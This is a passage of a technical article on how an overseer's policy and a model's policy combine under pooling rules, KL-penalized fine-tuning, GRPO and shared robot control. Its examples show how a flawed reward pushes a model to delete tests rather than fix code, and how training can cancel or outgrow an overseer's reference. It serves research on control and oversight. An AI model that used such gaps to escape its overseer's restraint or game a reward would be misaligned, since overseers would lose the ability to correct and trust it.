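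The rule also works badly with language models. A softmax model gives every text some probability, so if the overseer forbids even one text, however irrelevant to the task, the rule would always follow the overseer. If the overseer were also a softmax model, it would never give any text zero probability, and the rule would never switch. It makes more sense to check a short list of named hazards and treat any probability below a chosen threshold as a veto, although this moves the jump from zero to the threshold without removing it.

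For a named hazard H, a sliding weight removes the jump. This too is a construction made here. Let the model's weight be

(1 − w) · min{1, o(H) / m(H)}

and give the rest to the overseer. (If m(H) is zero, the model keeps its normal weight of 1 − w.) As o(H) approaches zero, so does the model's weight. The result is still a weighted average of the two policies, so every shared cap holds. Suppose the normal weights are equal, the overseer deletes 0.1% of the time and the model 10%. The model's weight shrinks to 0.5%, and the combined policy deletes about 0.15% of the time, compared with 5.05% under ordinary linear pooling. The price is that the model also loses nearly all its influence over the choice of repair.

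### Filters and Madansky's theorem

In *Externally Bayesian Groups*, Madansky proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Linear pooling fails this test, as the locked repository example showed. Madansky's theorem, which Elkin and Pettigrew state for two people, gives the exact conditions under which the order of filtering and pooling changes the result.

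Suppose a filter lets through only the outcomes in an event E. Filtering first and then pooling gives any event A the probability w · o(A | E) + (1 − w) · m(A | E). Pooling first and then filtering averages the same two conditional probabilities, but by Raiffa's formula the overseer's weight changes to

w′ = w · o(E) / ( w · o(E) + (1 − w) · m(E) )

The two results differ by (w − w′) · ( o(A | E) − m(A | E) ). The difference is zero only if one policy has all the weight, both policies pass the filter equally often, or both give A the same probability after filtering.

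For the coding assistant, the order makes no difference with a filter that blocks deletion, because both policies pass it 99% of the time. The order mattered so much for the locked repository's filter because the two policies pass it at very different rates. An engineer can therefore find the filters for which the order matters by comparing how often each policy passes them.

### Mixing an expert with a learner

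Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert, have long mixed two policies by choosing at random which one acts. They did this because a learner that makes one mistake can end up in situations the expert never met, where it makes more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

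Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act during training. In round i, the system follows the expert with probability βᵢ and the learner otherwise. It records what the expert would have done in every state it reaches, adds these examples to the data and retrains the learner. βᵢ starts at one and then falls, for example by a constant factor each round. The theory requires only that the average of βᵢ over the rounds tends to zero, and Ross and colleagues found that setting βᵢ to zero after the first round often works best.

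Conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002) instead mixes a new policy into the old one, as (1 − α) · old + α · new. A small α limits the damage the new policy can do. If α is 0.001, a run of 100 steps has less than a 10% chance of using the new policy at all. Ross and colleagues object that a mixture built this way still contains its worst policies and may be unstable, which is why DAgger returns a single policy.

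*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger's mixture as a protection against catastrophic errors, because the expert can step in when the learner's output is likely to be poor. A random draw doesn't provide that protection, since it takes no account of what the learner is about to do. With βᵢ at 0.5, half of the learner's catastrophic choices would still go through. (It also matters whether the program draws at every step or once per episode.)

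Robotics researchers now often use a gate instead of the draw. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit, and robot-gated methods, in which the robot requests help when its uncertainty is high. A human gate can enforce a veto if the person notices the forbidden act in time. With a robot gate, the veto depends on the robot's uncertainty being high when it is about to do the forbidden act.

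### Averaging actions instead of probabilities

Shared control, in which a person and a robot steer together, often uses a formula that looks like linear pooling:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here, though, the u's are commands, such as steering angles, and the controller adds them together. Suppose there is a tree ahead, and the person steers 30° to the left while the robot's policy steers 30° to the right. Under linear pooling with equal weights, the robot goes left half the time and right half the time, and always misses the tree. Averaging the commands gives 0°, which sends the robot straight into the tree. Both parties gave a collision zero probability, but averaging their actions makes it certain, so averaging actions doesn't even satisfy zero preservation.

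Trautman (2015) makes this point about whole trajectories in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) likewise warns that a blended action may be worse than either policy's own action. Averaging two safe commands is safe if every command between them is also safe, as is often true of speeds on an open road. Averaging has no meaning for the coding assistant, because no action lies halfway between rewriting a function and reverting a change.

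Trautman also worked out which assumptions would justify the average. If the person's intention and the robot's plan are each described by a bell curve, the product of the two curves peaks at a weighted average of their centres, with more weight on the narrower curve. Averaging actions is thus closer to multiplying probabilities than to linear pooling, and it depends on each party having a single preferred course.

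With a tree in the way, that assumption fails. Suppose the robot's plan has two good routes, with the left slightly better, and the person heads right. A controller that keeps only the robot's best route has to average left with right. Equal weights cause a crash, a high weight on the robot overrides the person's safe choice, and a high weight on the person gives them no help. If the controller keeps both routes and multiplies the full distributions, the product peaks near the right-hand route, which is safe and close to what the person wanted. Trautman ran no experiments, but *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that others have since applied his framework to wheelchair navigation. Many probabilistic methods still represent the person's intention as one bell curve centred on the current input, so they can't represent a person who is undecided between two routes.

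### What people make of blended control

In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) asked eight students to guide a robot's arm to an object on a table. In a timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached 100%. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. On some tasks, the researchers set the robot's policy to move toward the wrong object.

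On hard tasks with a correct policy, every participant was faster with the aggressive mode and preferred it. When the policy was wrong, the timid mode was faster and participants clearly preferred it. Overall, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer, on tasks that averaged about 28 seconds. Some participants said that after seeing the robot make a mistake they no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and that they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right. The robot's confidence depended only on how close the person's arm was to the object the policy had picked, so it could be high for the wrong object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the division of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

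Smith and colleagues use a more responsive weight. Their robot's share falls when its command points in a different direction from the person's, when the situation is unlike its training data, or when the person pushes harder. If the two commands are directly opposed, the robot's share drops almost to zero within a few steps, so the person steering left would soon have nearly full control. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to come close to the person's command, compared with 1.15 seconds under a fixed half-and-half blend and 0.15 under HG-DAgger. This delay is probably the paper's most useful number for oversight, because a person who has to wait a second for control can't reliably stop a fast mistake.

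The work mainly aimed to produce better training data. Robots trained on blended corrections succeeded on their own in 50% of attempts at scooping almonds and 70% at stowing a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% after HG-DAgger. Two of the authors supplied those corrections. In a separate study, 14 novices finished the tasks faster with blending, but the data were inconclusive on whether it reduced their workload, and there was evidence that they did not find it smoother. Robots trained on the novices' corrections also improved less. None of these experiments measured how often blended control did something that the person had ruled out.

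## Geometric pooling and what KL-regularized fine-tuning computes

Geometric pooling multiplies the two policies instead of drawing lots between them. For the coding assistant with equal weights, the geometric averages are:

- Rewrite the function: √(0.01 · 0.98) = 0.099
- Revert the last change: √(0.98 · 0.01) = 0.099
- Delete the test: √(0.01 · 0.01) = 0.010

These add up to 0.208, and dividing by that total gives 47.6%, 47.6% and 4.8%. Each policy deletes the test 1% of the time, but the combination deletes it almost five times as often. This matters even to developers who never meant to pool policies, because the target of fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty is also a geometric pool.

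### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref). Here π_ref is the reference policy and r(x) is the reward for response x. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out. Written in full, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

Since r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

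J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / ( π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The product π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution. Let S be its total over all responses, and divide by it:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / S

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log S − β · KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) discusses this formula, and *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) cites that paper for it. Actual training moves towards π* in small steps and may stop short of it.

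Suppose the reference policy makes one of the two acceptable repairs 99% of the time and deletes the test 1% of the time. A flawed reward function assigns an average of 0.5 to a repair, because repairs sometimes fail, and 1 to deleting the test, because that always clears the error. The optimal policy then deletes the test 2.7% of the time when β = 0.5, 11% when β = 0.2, and 60% when β = 0.1.

Multiplying π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescaling is the same as updating on a filter L, with L(x) = exp(r(x)/β). Because geometric pooling is externally Bayesian, training two models on the same reward with the same β and then pooling them geometrically gives the same optimum as pooling them first and training the pool. Koliander and colleagues restate a theorem about rules whose value for an outcome, before rescaling, depends only on the sources' probabilities for that outcome. Geometric pooling is the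 only such rule that satisfies external Bayesianity.

### Two ways to read the optimum as a pool

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, read π* as a pool of the reference policy and the reward. They turn the reward into a distribution, ρ(x) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x′)), which the psychologist Luce proposed as a model of choice. The optimum is then

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^1 · ρ(x)^(1/β)

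where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The weights are 1 for the reference and 1/β for the reward, so halving β doubles the reward's weight. Doubling every reward has the same effect, which means that a value of β says little unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

These weights add up to more than one, so the rule belongs to the wider multiplicative family and doesn't preserve unanimity. If π_ref and ρ both give one repair 60% and the other 40%, with β = 0.1, the odds for the first repair rise from 1.5 to 1.5 to the power 11, which gives it 98.9%. That might be reasonable when combining evidence, but for a policy it means that training can sharpen a mild habit into a near-certainty even though the reward corresponds to the same mild preference. Since ρ isn't any model's policy, this reading doesn't yet show an overseer and a model sharing control.

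A second reading does. Suppose engineers have trained a policy m with penalty β₁, so that m(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β₁). The optimum for another penalty, β₂, is then

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1 − β₁/β₂) · m(x)^(β₁/β₂)

Substituting the formula for m confirms this, because the exponents of π_ref add up to one and the reward ends up divided by β₂. The weights always sum to one. If β₂ is larger than β₁, both are positive, so the more strongly penalized policy is an ordinary geometric pool of the reference and the tuned policy. Doubling β gives equal weights. In the example with the flawed reward, the reference deletes the test 1% of the time and the policy trained with β = 0.1 deletes it 60% of the time. Pooling the two with equal weights gives 11%, the figure for β = 0.2. If β₂ is smaller than β₁, the reference's weight is negative, as in some guidance methods.

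If the reference policy reflects the overseer's judgement, it serves as o, and β sets the overseer's weight. Every theorem about geometric pools then applies to the fine-tuned policy.

### Which divergence leads to which rule

The link between KL penalties and geometric pooling goes deeper than fine-tuning. Koliander and colleagues also derive pooling rules by optimization, looking for the distribution q with the smallest weighted average divergence from the sources. The order of the arguments decides which rule comes out:

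- Minimizing w · KL(q‖o) + (1 − w) · KL(q‖m) gives the geometric pool.
- Minimizing w · KL(o‖q) + (1 − w) · KL(m‖q) gives the linear pool.

Let c_geo and c_lin be the geometric and linear pools, and let Z be the sum of o(x)^w · m(x)^(1−w) over all x. The weighted sum in the first case equals KL(q‖c_geo) − log Z, and in the second case it equals KL(c_lin‖q) plus a term that doesn't involve q. Each sum is therefore smallest when q equals the corresponding pool.

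KL(q‖o) averages over outcomes drawn from q, so it is infinite if q gives positive probability to any outcome that has zero probability under o. The best q therefore gives zero probability to every outcome that has zero probability under either policy. KL(o‖q) averages over outcomes drawn from the overseer's policy, so it is infinite if q gives zero probability to any outcome that has positive probability under o. In that case, the best q gives positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under at least one of the policies.

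For the coding assistant, the two pools are close by these measures. With natural logarithms, the average of KL(q‖o) and KL(q‖m) is 1.570 for the geometric pool and 1.593 for the linear pool. The average of KL(o‖q) and KL(m‖q) is 0.653 for the geometric pool and 0.630 for the linear pool. The pools differ by only 0.023 in each direction, but the rate at which the assistant deletes the test differs nearly fivefold. An average divergence gives little weight to rare outcomes, so it is a poor guide to rare harms.

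### Vetoes and the power-mean family

The geometric pooling formula lets the overseer veto outcomes, though the theorems about geometric pooling don't establish this. If o(x) = 0 and the overseer's weight w is positive, then o(x)^w = 0, so the product is zero however likely the model makes x, and rescaling leaves it at zero. The overseer can also veto an event, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. Similarly, in fine-tuning, any response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, as long as its reward is finite.

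An outcome with zero probability under the model's policy also has zero probability in the pool, so either policy can veto an outcome. A KL penalty protects much less well against outcomes that have a very small but nonzero probability under the reference policy.

The power-mean family, which Koliander and colleagues call Hölder pooling, shows where geometric pooling stands among the alternatives. For an exponent α other than zero, the rule is

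c(x) ∝ ( w · o(x)^α + (1 − w) · m(x)^α )^(1/α)

With α = 1 this is linear pooling, and as α approaches zero it becomes geometric pooling. With α = −1 it is the weighted harmonic average, rescaled. If o(x) is zero and α is positive, the overseer's term drops out and leaves (1 − w)^(1/α) · m(x), which is still positive, so the veto fails. If α is negative, o(x)^α grows without limit as o(x) approaches zero, and the average shrinks to zero. The veto therefore holds exactly when α ≤ 0.

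The table applies four members of the family, with equal weights, to two cases. In the first, the overseer would rewrite 60% of the time, revert 40% and never delete, while the model would rewrite 55% of the time, revert 35% and delete 10%. The second is the running example, in which both policies delete 1% of the time but disagree about the repair.

| Exponent α | Deletion rate when the overseer forbids it | Deletion rate when both policies delete 1% of the time |
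|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 4.8% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 20.2% |

A power mean never falls when α rises, and the mean of two equal numbers is the same for every α. Lowering α therefore reduces the weight of outcomes on which the policies disagree and does not change the weight of those on which they agree. Rescaling the weights to sum to one then raises the probability of the agreed outcomes. Geometric pooling has the highest α of the pools that respect the veto, so it inflates an agreed risk the least.

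Exponents above 1 restore the shared cap for each individual outcome, but an event made up of several outcomes can still exceed it. Suppose the overseer deletes the test 1% of the time with one command, and the model deletes it 1% of the time with a different command. If the two policies agree on everything else, the rule with α = 2 and equal weights deletes the test 1.4% of the time.

### How far an agreed risk can rise

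Hölder's inequality limits the damage from geometric pooling. Let A be an event with positive probability under both policies. For each outcome x in A, let p(x) = o(x)/o(A) and q(x) = m(x)/m(A), so that p and q each sum to one over A. A weighted geometric average never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic average:

p(x)^w · q(x)^(1−w) ≤ w · p(x) + (1 − w) · q(x)

Summing over A makes the right-hand side equal to one. Multiplying both sides by o(A)^w · m(A)^(1−w) then gives Hölder's inequality for this case:

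Σ o(x)^w · m(x)^(1−w) ≤ o(A)^w · m(A)^(1−w), with the sum running over A

If both policies give A at most ε, the right-hand side is at most ε. Dividing by Z gives the bound

c(A) ≤ ε / Z

Taking A to be the set of all outcomes shows that Z is at most 1, so the bound is never tighter than the original cap. For the coding assistant, Z is 0.208 and 1/Z is 4.8. The deletion rate equals the bound because deletion is a single outcome and both policies give it the full 1%.

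Z measures how well the two policies agree, from 1 when they are identical towards zero as they overlap less. Suppose the overseer reverts 99% of the time and otherwise deletes the test, while the model rewrites 99% of the time and otherwise deletes it. Reverting and rewriting are both safe, but each has zero probability under one of the policies, so the pool excludes them. It therefore deletes the test every time, although each policy does so only 1% of the time.

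Raising the overseer's weight w to 0.9 increases Z to 0.645 and lowers the deletion rate to 1.5%. In linear pooling, changing the weight has no effect on a rate on which the two policies agree. An operator can estimate Z without building the pool by sampling actions from the overseer's policy and averaging (m(x)/o(x))^(1−w). The estimate is likely to be poor for long texts, since small disagreements at many tokens multiply and can make Z tiny.

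By the second reading of the KL optimum, this result also applies to fine-tuning. Suppose the reference policy is the overseer's policy from the running example, and the reward is 1 for rewriting, 0 for reverting and 0.5 for deleting. With β ≈ 0.109, the optimum is exactly the model's policy from that example, which deletes the test 1% of the time. With β twice as large, the optimum is the equal-weight pool, which deletes it 4.8% of the time. An engineer who measured deletion before training, and again after training with the weaker penalty, would find 1% both times. If the engineer thought that rate was a little high and doubled β as a precaution, it would rise nearly fivefold. This happens because deletion earns an intermediate reward. As training moves probability from reverting to rewriting, there is a stage where neither repair dominates, and deletion gets a larger share.

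### Dependence on how one divides the outcomes

The earlier rain forecaster example is a mild case of the same effect. Because the two forecasters disagree about heavy and light rain, the total for rain before rescaling falls from 0.5 to 0.471, so the pooled probability of no rain goes up. Elkin and Pettigrew use the example to show that geometric pooling violates both local unanimity preservation and boundedness.

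In a language model the outcomes are texts, and most acts can be worded in many ways. Suppose the overseer and the model each stop and ask a person in 20% of cases, and otherwise write the same command. When asking, each uses its own favourite wording 399 times out of 400 and the other's wording once. Geometric pooling over texts with equal weights reduces the rate of asking from 20% to 2.4%, which removes most of this safeguard even though the two policies differ only in how they word the question.

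The effect favours whatever both policies phrase identically. Shell commands are shorter than explanations, warnings and refusals, and leave less room for variation. Pooling over texts therefore tends to make a harmful act more likely when the act is a command and the safe alternative is prose. For example, if both policies write the same deletion command 1% of the time, and their explanations differ in style as much as the questions did, the pooled policy writes the command about 9% of the time.

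Pooling over actions avoids this, but it requires the total probability of all the texts that lead to each action, and nobody can compute that exactly for a large model. It also leaves the problem of disagreement about the repairs. For one named hazard H, a two-step rule constructed here solves both. Pool H against everything else first, by averaging the logarithms of the odds:

c(H) / (1 − c(H)) = ( o(H) / (1 − o(H)) )^w · ( m(H) / (1 − m(H)) )^(1−w)

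The rule then divides the remaining probability among the other actions by geometric pooling. The combined odds of H lie between the two original odds, so the shared cap holds for H. If the overseer gives H zero probability, the combined odds are zero, so the veto holds too. The coding assistant deletes the test 1% of the time under this rule and splits the rest evenly between the two repairs.

The two-step rule is not externally Bayesian. In the locked-repository case, where a filter blocks reverting, filtering before pooling gives a deletion rate of 9.2%, while filtering after pooling gives 2.0%. The rule also needs at least one action other than H that both policies allow, and it protects only against hazards that someone has named.

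### GRPO is not a geometric pool

Whether a training method computes a geometric pool depends on the details of its penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, looks like ordinary KL-regularized training. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It also applies a penalty that its designers intended as an estimate of KL(π‖π_ref).

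Vojnovic and Yun worked out which policies GRPO leaves unchanged once training has settled. Their analysis ignores GRPO's clipping, a limit on the size of each update. The penalty does estimate KL(π‖π_ref) correctly when the current policy generated the samples. But training follows the penalty's gradient, and at a settled policy that gradient matches the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), apart from a constant that makes no difference. The settled policies satisfy

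π(x) = π_ref(x) / ( 1 − a(x)/β )

where a(x) is the answer's expected score minus the average expected score under π. A geometric pool would multiply the reference by an exponential of the score instead.

The difference is large when the reference gives the better-rewarded answer a low probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, GRPO samples in groups of two, β = 0.5, and the reference gives the better-rewarded answer a probability of 1%. By Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, GRPO settles at 51% for that answer, whereas the same scores with a true KL(π‖π_ref) penalty give 7%. In this setting, GRPO never settles below 1 − β for the better-rewarded answer, as long as its reference probability is above zero. With β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, that minimum is 96%. With the same β and very large groups, it is 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8%.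 So if a flawed reward favours deleting the test, a reference policy that almost never does so offers very little protection.

When the reference probability is exactly zero, the veto depends on an assumption. Every term in KL(π_ref‖π) contains the factor π_ref(x), so an outcome with zero reference probability adds nothing to the penalty, however often the new policy produces it. Vojnovic and Yun exclude such outcomes from the start, because the penalty as GRPO's designers wrote it would be infinite there. The settled probability therefore jumps at zero. In the example with β = 0.5, it is zero when the reference probability is zero and about 50% when the reference is one in a billion.

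Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. In large groups, it has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer. Vojnovic and Yun describe two fixes. Reweighting the penalty by the ratio of the new policy to the old one restores KL(π‖π_ref), and not dividing by the standard deviation restores the original reward scale. With both changes, the optimum is again π_ref · exp(r/β) after rescaling, with a slightly different constant in place of β. With only the first change, the optimum has the exponential form, but the scores depend on the policy and there can be more than one solution.

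### Several reference models

A developer could also penalize divergence from both the overseer's policy and a second model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem exactly for any number of references. If the penalty is a weighted sum of KL(π‖π_ref,i), the optimum is the geometric pool of the references, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The proof uses the identity given earlier, which turns several divergences into a single divergence from the pool.

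Reversing the arguments to KL(π_ref,i‖π) replaces the geometric pool with the linear pool, and the reward enters as a fraction of the same form as in GRPO. As Aminian and colleagues describe, the geometric pool gives positive probability only to responses that all the references allow, while the linear pool gives it to any response that at least one reference allows. So a developer who wants the overseer's prohibitions to hold needs KL(π‖π_ref,i). One who wants to preserve limits the references agree on needs KL(π_ref,i‖π), but neither order preserves limits once a reward favours the hazard.

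An earlier method by Le and colleagues (2024) maximized a lower bound on the objective because no exact solution was available. According to Aminian and colleagues, its solution combines the references by a weighted harmonic average, which is the power mean with α = −1. Under that mean, the coding assistant's deletion rate was 20%. A seemingly harmless approximation to the objective can thus change the pooling rule and therefore the risk.

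Aminian and colleagues proved upper limits on the error from learning the reward from n human comparisons. Measured on the penalized objective, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the geometric version and 1/√n for the linear one. Measured on the reward alone, both limits shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded, and the paper includes no experiments.

### A reference that moves with the model

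Two references can also be two versions of the same model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, observe that standard training holds a model close to its initial policy π₀, to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, and also close to its current policy, to keep the updates stable. The two restrictions conflict more and more as training proceeds. They replaced both with a penalty of β times the weighted sum

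w · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − w) · KL(π‖π_current)

and showed that this equals a single penalty towards the geometric pool of the two policies, up to a constant.

In a test on helpful dialogue, a language model compared each trained model's responses with those of the initial model. It preferred the responses from standard training (the PPO algorithm) 81% of the time and those from the combined penalty 88% of the time, or 90% with clipping added. A simpler algorithm based on the same idea won an average of 92.4% of comparisons over three tasks, while GRPO won 85.2%. Most of that gain came from summarization, where the simpler algorithm won 98% and GRPO won 83%. On the harmlessness task, the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

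A short calculation shows what the moving reference does to the overseer's influence. Suppose training repeats the update, with the same rewards, until the policy stops changing. Then π is also the current policy, so

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)^w · π(x)^(1−w) · exp(r(x)/β)

Dividing by π(x)^(1−w) and raising both sides to the power 1/w gives

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( r(x) / (wβ) )

In the long run, the method is ordinary KL-regularized training with a penalty of wβ instead of β. He and colleagues fixed β at 0.05 and varied w. With w = 0.1, the lasting penalty for departing from the initial policy is 0.005, a tenth of the nominal value. With w = 0 there is no lasting penalty, which fits their observation that the model exploited the reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked the token that marks the end. An overseer whose policy serves as π₀ should therefore judge the restraint on the model by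 wβ, because β alone overstates it.

### Averaging logits during training

Gan and Zhu drop the penalty and make the pool part of the model. At each token, they average the logits of a trainable policy and a frozen reference model that was trained on example answers, which pools the two geometrically. They then adjust the trainable policy with GRPO to increase the pool's reward.

They tested the method on three sets of questions (two of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge), with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In all nine combinations of question set and model size, the pool was about as accurate as GRPO with a KL penalty, or more accurate. The reference followed the required answer format more reliably than the trained policy in eight of the nine combinations, and the trained policy solved more problems in eight. On one problem about the radius of a circle,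 the reference made an algebra mistake and gave 6 in the correct format. The trained policy worked out the right answer, 5, but never put it in the required box, while the pool gave 5 in a box.

Gan and Zhu also compared ways of averaging before any reinforcement learning, on 500 school mathematics problems. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none of them, because it never used the required format, and the reference solved 39.8%. Averaging their logits with equal weights raised this to 55.6%, while averaging their probabilities at each token gave 50.6% at best, with 60% of the weight on the reference. Picking one of the two models at random for each response could not have beaten 39.8%. A pool can do better or worse than both of its members because its behaviour need not lie between theirs.

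A geometric pool with a fixed weight restrains a model only if the model isn't trained through the pool. Otherwise, the trainable policy can learn to cancel the reference. Let z* be any set of logits that would maximize the reward. The pool reaches z* if the trainable policy's logits become (z* − w · z_ref)/(1 − w). For example, suppose the reference gives deletion odds of 1 to 99 and the weights are equal. If the trainable policy learns odds of 99 to 1, the pool deletes half the time. Gan and Zhu count this as a possible advantage, because it lets training compensate for the reference's shortcomings. But if the reference stands for an overseer, training can compensate for the overseer's judgement in the same way, except where the overseer gives an action a probability of exactly zero.

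### Pools that form in a network of models

Pooling can also happen without anyone choosing a rule. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies models that each train on their own preference data while observing one another. In one version, each model's reference policy is the weighted geometric average of the current policies of the models it observes. Each round therefore pools those policies geometrically and then applies a reward update.

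Unlike a single pool, repeated rounds concentrate the policies on one response, because each round multiplies in the rewards again. That response is the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards, where a model's weight is its influence divided by its β. A model's influence is its long-run share of the network's attention, including indirect attention through other models. In an experiment, three language models trained on different attributes of a human-rated data set arrived at the response with the highest weighted sum.

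In a worked example, a central model has a quarter of the influence and two others have three eighths each, with equal values of β. The central model's reward is 6 for response A and 0 for response B. The other two have rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B. The weighted sums are 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so all three models converge on A. If the preferences stay the same but each model scores a response by how often it beats the other models' current responses, all three converge on B, because a strong preference then counts for no more than a certain win.

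The important case for an overseer is a model that never updates. In the version with fixed rewards, a single frozen model prevents the collapse onto one response if the other models attend to it, directly or through others. Its influence can still be weak. In Vojnović's example, models learn from a frozen central model and give it 20% of their attention, and each ends up with the central model's preference plus five times its own. The same factor of 1/w appears when He and colleagues' update runs until it settles. If each follower attends to a central model twice as much as that model attends to all its followers together, the central model has two thirds of the influence, regardless of the number of followers.

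## Why a KL penalty is not a veto, and what a ratio cap adds

A KL penalty vetoes an action only if the overseer's policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax model never does. When a language model stands in for the overseer, an action the overseer would reject therefore gets a very small probability. The protection this offers depends on how far training can raise that probability.

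### Raising a one-in-a-million response

Suppose the overseer forbids a particular response, and the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a million. A flawed reward function assigns 1 to this response and 0 to every other. By the formula for the KL optimum, training multiplies the odds of the forbidden response by exp(1/β):

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the forbidden response |
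|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the forbidden response from rare to nearly certain. A policy that always produces this response incurs a penalty of β · log(1,000,000), or 13.8 · β. The penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is more than the reward of 1, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators that exploit flaws in their reward, applies the same arithmetic to any pair of outputs, replacing the 1 with the difference between the two outputs' rewards.

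Some developers set a KL budget, a fixed limit on the divergence, instead of a penalty. The unit is the nat, which is what the KL formula gives with natural logarithms. If a policy produces the forbidden response with probability a and otherwise follows the reference, its divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = a · log(a / 0.000001) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a) / 0.999999)

For a = 0.095 this comes to 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00, so a limit of one nat is loose enough to let a one-in-a-million response rise to 9.5%. That makes the response 95,000 times more likely, and the logarithm of 95,000 is 11.5. But the divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs, and only 9.5% of them contribute that 11.5. A limit of ten nats allows a probability of 76%, and 13.8 nats allows certainty. Over a 1,000-token response, one nat averages 0.001 nats per token, which looks negligible on a training dashboard.

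### References that imitate the overseer

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reference trained by imitation can't rule out actions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. In those situations, even a well-trained reference may not give forbidden acts a probability far below one in a million.

Training a reference policy to imitate the overseer makes KL(o‖π_ref) small, but it doesn't ensure that a fine-tuned policy avoids actions the overseer never takes. Suppose the overseer never deletes a test and the reference does so 1% of the time. Then KL(o‖π_ref) is only 0.01 nats. A fine-tuned policy identical to the reference has KL(π‖π_ref) = 0, yet KL(π‖o) is infinite because the policy sometimes deletes a test.

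Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the overseer. It starts by giving a hypothesis that takes k bits to write as a program a weight of 2^(−k), so simpler hypotheses count for more. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the overseer well, and any simple event that has never happened. A second program can copy the first until the event happens and pursue high reward from then on.
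2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which cover the event, the reward function and the level of reward to aim for. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the overseer changes the ratio of their weights.
4. After the event, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of about 2^(−Δ). A fine-tuned policy can switch to that behaviour for a one-off cost of about Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats.

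If Δ were 20, the share would be about one in a million and the KL divergence would be 13.9 nats. Realistic descriptions would be longer, but the divergence doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life. More training data doesn't help much either. As the data grows, some simple events that had never happened will occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

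Language models only roughly resemble this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. An agent played a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. With the usual per-token KL penalty, the agent either found a high-reward strategy and pursued it regardless of the penalty, or never learned anything. The researchers then built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

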